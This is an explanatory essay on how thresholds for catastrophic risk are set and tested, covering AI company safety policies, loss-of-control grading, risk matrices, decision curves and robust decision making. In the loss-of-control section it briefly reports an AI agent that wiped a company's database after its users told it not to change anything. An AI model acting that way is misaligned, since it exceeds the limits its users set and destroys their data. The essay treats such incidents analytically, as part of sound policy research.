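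Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Companies often promised only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. Some weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification. The scores involve judgement and describe written policies from 2025, so a company might behave better or worse than its score suggests.

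In a 2026 review that drew on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues conclude that AI thresholds are still mostly qualitative or based on capabilities. They say the phrase "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, for example, identifies the right concern but is too vague to enforce consistently. In another 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds mainly establish that harm is possible, which makes it hard to judge whether a safeguard is proportionate.

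Replacing these phrases with probabilities will be difficult. Most current models of AI risk assume that the steps towards a disaster are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Suppose an attack requires three steps, each with a 10% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack has a 0.1% chance of success. If the same skill determines all three, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance is 10%. If safeguards were required above a probability of 1%, whether the AI model needed them would depend on the assumption about independence. A risk model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and there is little data on any of them.

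### When a developer cannot rule out a capability

Tests often leave developers unsure whether a model has reached a capability threshold, so they also need a confidence threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. It had not established that the model was capable enough to require them, but it could no longer rule this out. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" biological capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level.

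Both companies required less evidence to add safeguards than they would have needed to show that the danger was real. As with the harmful chemicals, this is sensible if a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm.

"Cannot rule out" is still incomplete as a threshold because it doesn't specify a probability, and no test can show that the chance is zero. One company might consider a capability ruled out when there is a 10% chance that the model has it, and another only when the chance is 0.1%. Ruling out a capability also becomes harder as models improve. A developer can rule out help with a biological weapon if a model fails simple biology questions, but not if the model passes every available test. Many models would then need safeguards by default, and the important question would be how well the safeguards work.

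### Grading the loss of control

Definitions of losing control of AI differ on how bad and how lasting the loss must be. The EU code's definition could include an incident in which an AI agent wiped a company's database after its users had told it not to change anything. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, requires "no clear path to regaining control", which would exclude this incident because people regained control easily.

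The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes three grades of loss of control. A *deviation* causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

They grade incidents by severity (how many people an incident affects and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing). Persistence differs from irreversibility. If engineers shut down a faulty AI system within an hour, but the aquifer it poisoned will stay unsafe for a century, the incident has low persistence even though the damage would be irreversible under a 50-year threshold.

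To see where published scenarios fell, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios involving loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They converted each estimate into a score from 0 to 100 with the formula

score = 100 × log(damage in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

They placed the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion, which gives a score of 62. The figure is a threshold from a 2011 US government assessment, adjusted for inflation. That assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, but used a threshold of only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure.

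The choice between those figures does not change how the 12 scenarios are classified. The least costly would do $30 billion of damage, so all 12 would lie above any boundary between $100 million and $30 billion. The choice would matter for real incidents, which have so far been much smaller than the scenarios in the literature.

The upper boundary is less satisfactory. On a logarithmic scale, an event that destroyed half of the $550 trillion would score 98, almost the same as extinction. The review also leaves out scenarios where humans survive but permanently lose their power over the future, because the outcomes are so uncertain. Such a future could count as an existential catastrophe under Greaves's definition, but it fits neither the bounded grade, which requires that containment be possible, nor the example of extinction.

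The graph also uses the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario lies on a diagonal and the second axis adds no information. A $50 billion blackout that ends in a day would get the same persistence score as a $50 billion fraud that nobody can stop for years. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can differ and do not intend the boundaries to be exact. The grades help explain what people mean by loss of control, but a regulator would need a separate measure of persistence, such as the time needed to stop the harm.

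### Fixed limits or sliding scales?

A rule can set a fixed limit, at which the required response changes suddenly, or a sliding scale, on which the response becomes stricter as the risk grows. HSE uses both. It sets a fixed upper limit, and below that limit the duty depends on the cost and benefit of further protection.

Fixed limits help companies plan, because companies know in advance what they may do. The limits also commit a company before it sees the results. Koessler and colleagues point out that a developer with a finished model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. If the developer has already published a limit, outsiders can see when the developer breaks or raises it.

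But a fixed limit creates an incentive to manipulate the estimate. Suppose a company may not release a product if the chance of a $1 billion accident exceeds 1 in 10,000, and its honest estimate is 1.1 in 10,000. Lowering the estimate by a tenth would allow it to release the product. If the company instead paid a charge equal to the expected loss, it would owe $110,000, and the same change would save it only $11,000. Two almost equally dangerous products would also face similar charges, whereas a fixed limit could allow one and block the other.

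A sliding charge still rewards companies for underestimating risks, and underestimating by a factor of ten would save $99,000. It also never requires a company to stop, so a developer that expects to earn billions would pay and continue. Nobody could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe. A duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable doesn't involve a charge, but critics quoted by Koessler and colleagues consider it vague and say it can discourage innovation.

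A regulator can make the jump less abrupt by setting several fixed limits, each with a different response. For example, it could require a company to run more tests above the first limit, notify its board and the regulator above the second, and halt above the third. Small errors in the estimate would then matter less, and there would still be a level of risk that no profit can justify. This approach would not help if estimates were wrong by a factor of 100, as they could be in the three-step attack, because the same model could then fall below the first limit or above the third.

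For AI, combining a fixed upper limit on risk with duties that increase with risk below that limit seems better than using either alone, provided that someone outside the company checks the risk estimates. Without outside checks, a precise limit may only encourage companies to produce precise-looking estimates just below it. A sliding scale would have the same weakness and would make it harder to tell when a company had broken a commitment.

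## How can a threshold assumption be stated and tested?

Outsiders can check a risk estimate against a threshold only if the threshold is stated in full. Many published thresholds leave out something that affects the result, such as the period they cover or how to group the deaths. A complete statement has seven items. The table shows them for an invented health agency deciding whether to fund protection against pandemics.

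| Item | The agency's statement |
|---|---|
| Quantity | deaths from one pandemic, including deaths from the disruption it causes |
| Cut-off | act if the chance of over 10 million deaths is at least 1% |
| Time horizon | from now until 2100 |
| Population | everyone in the world |
| Evidence standard | the median of three independent models |
| Reason for the value | existing vaccine reserves could handle a smaller pandemic, and the programme roughly breaks even at 1% |
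| Who chose it | the agency's board, before it saw any estimates |

HSE's criterion for large industrial accidents gives most of these items, including the reason for its value, but California's SB 53 doesn't even set a probability.

Recording who chose the threshold, and when, makes it harder to pick one that fits a known result. Recording why it was chosen helps readers judge when to revise it. For example, if the agency doubled its vaccine reserves, the 10 million figure should probably rise.

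### Risk matrices

Many organisations use thresholds without stating them, because they rank hazards with a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one axis and bands of severity on the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, each axis typically has between three and eight bands.

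Every boundary between bands in a risk matrix is a threshold. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) uses a matrix with five levels of severity and six of frequency, which contains nine cut-offs and thirty decisions about colour. One cut-off separates medium from high severity at 15 extra days in hospital, but a manager who sees only a yellow square can't tell where the cut-offs were set or how the colours were chosen.

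Some boundaries are vague as well as hidden. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example from the safety standard for road vehicles. One level of exposure covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. A situation that occurs six times a year could belong to either. Moving a borderline hazard down a level can halve product development effort, so engineers have an incentive to argue for the lower level.

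#### Reversed rankings

A matrix can also rank hazards in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example from the risk analyst Tony Cox, in which one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The small spills would be rated negligible in severity and get a medium overall score, while the large spill would get a high one. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the large one.

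*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such errors can make a matrix worse than choosing at random. Vatanpour and colleagues describe Cox's proof, which uses a matrix with two bands on each axis. Frequency and severity run from 0 to 1, with the boundary between bands at 0.5, and risk is frequency times severity. The matrix rates a hazard as low risk if both scores are in the low band, high risk if both are in the high band, and medium risk otherwise. In the example, more severe hazards are rarer, with frequency equal to 0.75 minus severity.

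| Severity | Frequency | Matrix rating | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | low | 0.140 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | medium | 0.065 |

Every hazard rated medium on this line has a risk below 0.125, and every hazard rated low has a risk of at least 0.125. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of medium and low hazards in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would rank half correctly. The assumption that worse hazards are rarer is realistic, because safety managers have usually worked hardest to prevent the worst accidents.

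Careful design reduces the errors. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains three conditions that Cox proposed:

- Every red hazard has a higher risk than every green one.
- A small rise in frequency and severity never moves a hazard straight from green to red.
- As far as possible, hazards with equal risk get the same colour if that colour is red or green.

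Only one three-colour pattern for a three-by-three matrix meets all three conditions. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow. This pattern still misranks some hazards. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.3 and a severity of 0.95 is green, though its risk of 0.285 is more than twice that of a yellow hazard with a likelihood and severity of 0.35. No rectangular grid can avoid such errors, because lines of equal risk are curved.

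It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's argument using Canadian data on twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions. Rarer infections did tend to be more severe, and the green cells contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But the real data contained no reversal between colours, and the researchers produced one only by adding hazards generated from an equation they had fitted to the data. They advise people to keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to rely on them alone.

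Their calculated risks also depend on a hidden judgement about severity. They gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and the mild TT virus a severity of 10. TT virus is 300,000 times as common in their data, so its calculated risk is 30 times as high. Anyone who thinks an HIV infection is over 300,000 times as bad as a TT virus infection would rank HIV as the greater risk. Replacing colours with numbers helps mainly because it exposes such judgements.

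Matrices also encourage people to split hazards. On the blood study's frequency scale, a hazard with a frequency of 0.002 falls in the medium band. If an analyst splits it into five separate causes with a frequency of 0.0004 each, all five fall in the low band. The total risk is the same, but a matrix has no rule for adding their frequencies.

### Exceedance curves

Krisper would replace matrices with loss exceedance curves, which show the probability of exceeding each size of loss. An analyst estimates a range for each uncertain quantity, such as how fast a disease spreads and how many of those infected die. A computer draws a value from each range, calculates the loss and repeats this thousands of times. If 500 of 10,000 simulated centuries contain a pandemic with over 1 million deaths, the curve passes through 5% at 1 million deaths.

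Readers can apply any harm threshold to the finished curve, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one for them. The curve also shows when a ranking of hazards depends on the threshold. Suppose hazard X has a 5% chance of killing over 1 million people and a tail exponent of 0.5, while hazard Y has an 8% chance and an exponent of 1. At a threshold of 10 million, X has a 1.6% chance and Y has 0.8%. The curves cross at 2.56 million deaths, so two people who set their thresholds on either side of that figure will disagree about which hazard is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

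The curve is weakest at its far end, where there are few past events to check it against. If X's exponent is between 0.4 and 0.7, its chance of killing over 100 million people is between 0.2% and 0.8%. Running more simulations doesn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the inputs. The analyst should therefore surround the curve with a band that widens as losses grow.

An exceedance curve also doesn't determine how much risk to accept. Krisper would compare it with a second curve representing an organisation's appetite for risk. But the second curve is a set of thresholds like HSE's, and Evans and Verlander's objections to such lines apply to it.

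### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis calculates how much good a precaution must do to justify its cost, so analysts can judge the precaution without choosing an acceptable risk. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, considers officials who must decide on a policy even though they can't quantify its benefits or costs. The method lets them ask whether the missing number is likely to be above or below the break-even value. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) presents it as a way for analysts to help with decisions that ultimately belong to a president and their appointees. The US Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations, recommends that agencies report break-even values but treats them as only one source of guidance.

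Suppose a rule requiring stronger storage tanks at chemical plants would cost $200 million a year, and a major explosion would do $10 billion of damage. By the break-even formula, the rule pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of an explosion by at least 2 percentage points. If explosions have happened about once in 25 years, the current chance is around 4%, so the rule would have to prevent half of them. Engineers can judge whether stronger tanks would do that. If explosions happen only once a century, the rule can't pay for itself, because even perfect tanks would lower the chance by only 1 point.

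The method works best when only one number is missing. If the damage could be anywhere from $4 billion to $40 billion, the required reduction is anywhere from 5 points to 0.5. Sunstein acknowledges in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that reasonable-looking projections can easily produce very wide ranges of benefits. He replies that some values in a range may be implausible and may come only from interested parties. That is often true of financial rules, but the extremes are harder to exclude for a catastrophe that has never happened. In that case, the analyst should report a break-even value for each plausible size of loss.

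A policy can pass the test and still be worse than an alternative. Suppose the stronger tanks would lower the chance of an explosion by 5 points, which is worth $500 million a year, or $300 million after costs. Better sensors might cost $100 million and lower it by 4.5 points, for a net benefit of $350 million, which would make them the better choice even though the tanks easily break even.

### Decision curves

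Doctors face the same problem when they decide how likely a disease must be before they treat it. In 2006 Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which compares tests and treatment policies across a range of probability thresholds. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives the formula

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p<sub>t</sub>/(1 − p<sub>t</sub>)

Here n is the number of patients, TP is the number of true positives (sick patients the policy treats), and FP is the number of false positives (healthy patients it treats). The threshold p<sub>t</sub> is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good.

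The last fraction follows from that definition. Suppose treating a sick patient does good B and treating a healthy one does harm H. At the threshold, expected good equals expected harm, so p<sub>t</sub>B = (1 − p<sub>t</sub>)H, and H/B = p<sub>t</sub>/(1 − p<sub>t</sub>). A threshold of 5% therefore implies that failing to treat the disease is 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, as *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains. If treatment costs C for everyone and saves eL for a sick patient, then H = C, B = eL − C, and the threshold is the break-even probability, C/(eL).

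The formula also applies to the regulator who tested 1,000 chemicals, 100 of them harmful. The next table gives the net benefit per 1,000 chemicals, measured in harmful chemicals banned.

| Policy | Threshold of 5% | Threshold of 20% | Threshold of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban everything | 53 | −125 | −800 |
| Ban scores above 1.00 | 76 | 48 | −59 |
| Ban scores above 1.64 | 62 | 53 | 19 |
| Ban scores above 2.33 | 37 | 35 | 28 |
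| Ban nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plotting each row as a line shows where the best policy changes. The regulator should ban everything if the threshold is below about 2%, use the most lenient cut-off from there to 17%, the middle one from 17% to 43%, and the strictest from 43% to 80%, and ban nothing above 80%. People who disagree about whether the threshold should be 5% or 15% can therefore agree to use the most lenient cut-off.

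Decision curves are valuable because harms are often hard to measure. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, describes the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a false positive as unknown in most applications. A decision curve needs only a plausible range for their ratio.

The method needs a record of which patients turned out to be sick or which chemicals turned out harmful. Researchers have such records for common diseases but not for the collapse of civilisation. The result also depends on how common the danger is. If only 10 of the 1,000 chemicals were harmful, the middle cut-off would become better than the lenient one at a threshold of about 2% instead of 17%.

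Analysts also have to judge which thresholds to plot. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* plots them from 5% to 50% for opioid misuse screening. That range would be useless for a catastrophe so bad that a 0.1% chance justifies action. The formula also treats all true positives as equally valuable, so analysts would have to add weights if some dangers were much larger than others.

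### Multiverse analysis

A decision curve shows the effect of one threshold, but a study of risk may contain dozens of choices that affect its result. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) point out that researchers can turn the same raw data into many data sets, depending on what they exclude and how they code the rest, and that each data set can give a different result. In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the reasonable options for each choice and repeat the analysis with every combination. Steegen and colleagues do this for a study of how fertility affects women's religiosity and political attitudes, and find that relying on a single data set can be misleading.

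A multiverse analysis of the rat livers that the pathologists disagreed about could combine two ways of classifying borderline slides, three models for extrapolating to low doses and two rules for excluding sick animals, giving 12 estimates of the cancer risk. If all 12 are above the regulator's limit, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If only four are above it and all four use the same extrapolation model, the regulator knows which choice to investigate.

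The method is most useful when nobody has a strong reason to prefer one option. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026) observes that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong basis in theory. But if there is good evidence that one extrapolation model is wrong, including it for completeness makes the result look less certain than it is.

*Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) warns that researchers can also manipulate the list of options by selectively adding or omitting combinations, and recommends asking a wider group of people to propose them. This makes it harder for one team to get the answer it wants. But a crowd drawn from one field may share blind spots, and every combination still uses the same raw data, so if the original experimenters mislabelled the rats, all 12 estimates will be wrong.

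### Robust decision making

Multiverse analysis shows how a study's results vary with the choices made in it, while in robust decision making, analysts start with a policy and search for the conditions under which it fails. The method is meant for deep uncertainty, which RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* defines as a situation in which the parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are. Lempert, Groves and colleagues describe the method in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* (2006). Analysts propose a strategy, find clusters of futures in which it does badly, and compare ways of hedging against those futures. They can then test the improved strategy in the same way.

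In the earlier example, the government could drain a glacial lake above a city for $300 million. Suppose nobody trusts the estimates of the chance of a flood or the damage it would do. Analysts simulate 1,000 futures, in which the chance ranges evenly from 0% to 4% and the damage from $10 billion to $30 billion. They count waiting as a failure if its expected loss is more than $300 million, which happens in about 590 of the futures.

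The next step is to describe the failures simply. Waiting fails in about 95% of the futures where the chance of a flood is above 2%, and those futures include about 80% of all the failures. The other failures occur where the chance is between 1% and 2% and the damage is above $15 billion. A study of the dam would therefore be worth commissioning if it could show whether the chance is above 2%.

They can also look for a hedge, such as partly draining the lake. Suppose this would cost $60 million and halve the expected damage. Its total expected cost would exceed $300 million in about 350 futures, compared with 590 for waiting. But partial drainage is worse than waiting wherever the expected loss from a flood is below $120 million.

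Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, says the method is meant to improve decisions, not predictions. It still needs a computer model of the consequences, a range for each uncertain quantity and a threshold that defines failure. Waiting fails in 590 of 1,000 futures, but it would fail in only about 230 if the government could tolerate an expected loss of $600 million. The search also can't find dangers outside its ranges, such as a flood that did $50 billion of damage. Nor does the count of 590 mean that waiting has a 59% chance of failing, because the analysts spread the futures evenly to explore the possibilities, not because they considered them equally likely.

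#### Why measures of robustness disagree

Analysts who test policies in the same futures can still disagree about which one is most robust. The table below gives the percentage of years in which three hypothetical water plans would meet a city's demand. Regret is the gap between a plan's result and the best plan's result in the same future.

| Plan | Wet future | Normal future | Dry future | Average | Worst result | Largest regret |
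|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 40 | 75 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 25 |
| C | 85 | 80 | 55 | 73 | 55 | 15 |

Plan A has the best average, B has the best worst-case result and C has the smallest maximum regret. Some analysts instead count the futures in which a plan meets a minimum standard. B ranks first if the standard is 60%, because it is the only plan that meets it in every future, but A ranks first if the standard is 90%, because no other plan ever meets it.

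*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) traces disagreements between robustness measures to three steps in their calculation. Analysts first decide whether to use the results directly, convert them into regrets or record only whether they meet a standard. They then choose which futures to count, such as the worst one or all of them. Finally, they combine the results into one score, for example by taking an average or measuring how much the results vary. Two measures usually rank a pair of policies the same way if they share all three steps, or if one policy outperforms the other in most futures.

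One study compared ten measures in three cases: 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply, 19 policies for operating Lake Como in Italy, and 11 plans for flood protection on a hypothetical Dutch river. Whether measures agreed depended most on how they combined results. One measure, based on how peaked the distribution of results is, agreed with some others on only 8% of pairs of Adelaide plans.

The choice of futures could also affect the ranking. Rankings by average result and by worst result agreed on at least 90% of pairs of plans for Lake Como and the Dutch river, but on only 41% for Adelaide. Many Adelaide plans never met demand in their worst future, so they tied when ranked by worst result.

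A decision-maker can therefore choose a measure by its purpose. Counting the futures that meet a standard suits a city that must not run out of water, while regret suits one worried about building too much. *How robust is a robust policy?* (Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt, 2016) compares five measures on European energy policy and recommends using several. The choice of measure doesn't matter if the measures agree, but if they disagree, it is better to report which measure favours which plan than to average the rankings, which would hide the reason for the disagreement.

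McPhail and colleagues leave out methods that look for crossover points, where one option becomes better than another, because those methods don't produce a robustness score. But a crossover point is more useful than a score for testing a threshold.

### Nine combinations of thresholds

The health agency can test its thresholds in this way. Suppose its models give a 5% chance of a pandemic this century that kills over 1 million people, with a tail exponent of 0.5, and assume that at most one such pandemic will happen. Raising the harm threshold tenfold then divides the probability by √10, or about 3.2. The board chose a harm threshold of 10 million deaths and a probability threshold of 1%, but some experts would have preferred other values. The table shows when the agency would act under three values of each threshold.

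| Harm threshold | Chance of exceeding it | Probability threshold of 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths | 5% | act | act | act |
| 10 million deaths | 1.58% | act | act | don't act |
| 100 million deaths | 0.5% | act | don't act | don't act |

The agency acts in six of the nine cells. If the tail exponent is 1 instead of 0.5, each tenfold rise in the harm threshold divides the probability by ten, and the agency acts in only four.

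The agency might also add an irreversibility threshold and count only pandemics from which the affected societies would need more than 50 years to recover. Suppose 30% of pandemics at each size meet this condition. With the original exponent, every probability is then 30% of its previous value, and the agency acts in three cells.

| Assumptions | Over 1 million | Over 10 million | Over 100 million | Cells with action |
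|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.5 | 5% | 1.58% | 0.5% | 6 |
| Exponent 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 4 |
| Exponent 0.5, 30% irreversible | 1.5% | 0.47% | 0.15% | 3 |

#### Why the count is not a probability

The share of cells that support action depends on which thresholds the analyst included, so it should not be read as the probability that action is right. In the first grid, six cells out of nine (67%) support action. Adding a probability threshold of 0.1% would raise the share to 9 out of 12 (75%), and adding one of 10% instead would lower it to 6 out of 12 (50%), without any new evidence about pandemics.

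The cells also aren't possible states of the world. The tail exponent is a fact the agency is unsure about, so the agency can sensibly assign probabilities to different values. If it considers exponents of 0.5 and 1 equally likely, the chance of over 10 million deaths is the average of 1.58% and 0.5%, or 1.04%, which is just enough to trigger action. A harm threshold, however, is a choice, and no future evidence will show that 10 million was correct. People can be unsure which threshold they should use, but they would have to weigh the reasons for each, and a grid gives every cell the same weight.

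The table also omits the cost of acting. A programme that cost more than it could ever save would be a mistake in all nine cells, and a nearly free one might be worthwhile in all of them.

#### Reporting switching points

A better report gives the values at which the recommendation changes. For a probability threshold p and a tail exponent α, the agency acts as long as the harm threshold is no higher than

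1 million × (5%/p)<sup>1/α</sup>

For the irreversible pandemics, 1.5% replaces 5%.

| Probability threshold | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.5, 30% irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 278 million deaths | 17 million | 25 million |
| 1% | 25 million | 5 million | 2.25 million |
| 3% | 2.8 million | 1.7 million | below 1 million |

These figures don't depend on which harm thresholds a grid includes. With a probability threshold of 1% and an exponent of 0.5, people who define a catastrophe as 5 million or 20 million deaths should support the programme, but people who define it as 50 million should not. With an exponent of 1, the limit falls to 5 million, so the board's own threshold of 10 million would no longer lead to action.

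The board can also keep its two thresholds and find out how wrong each estimate would have to be to change the decision. It would stop recommending action if:

- the chance of over 1 million deaths were below 3.2%, instead of 5%
- the tail exponent were above 0.70, instead of 0.5
- it counted only irreversible pandemics, and fewer than 63% qualified.

Each figure comes from changing one assumption and leaving the others alone, so the figures can make a decision look more robust than it is. Suppose the exponent is 0.6 and 75% of pandemics are irreversible. Neither value would reverse the decision by itself, but together they lower the chance of an irreversible pandemic with over 10 million deaths to 0.94%, and the agency shouldn't act. The report should also give the combinations at which the decision changes. If s is the share of pandemics that are irreversible, the highest exponent that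 still leads to action is log<sub>10</sub>(5s), which is 0.70 when s is 100%, 0.60 when it is 80% and 0.40 when it is 50%.
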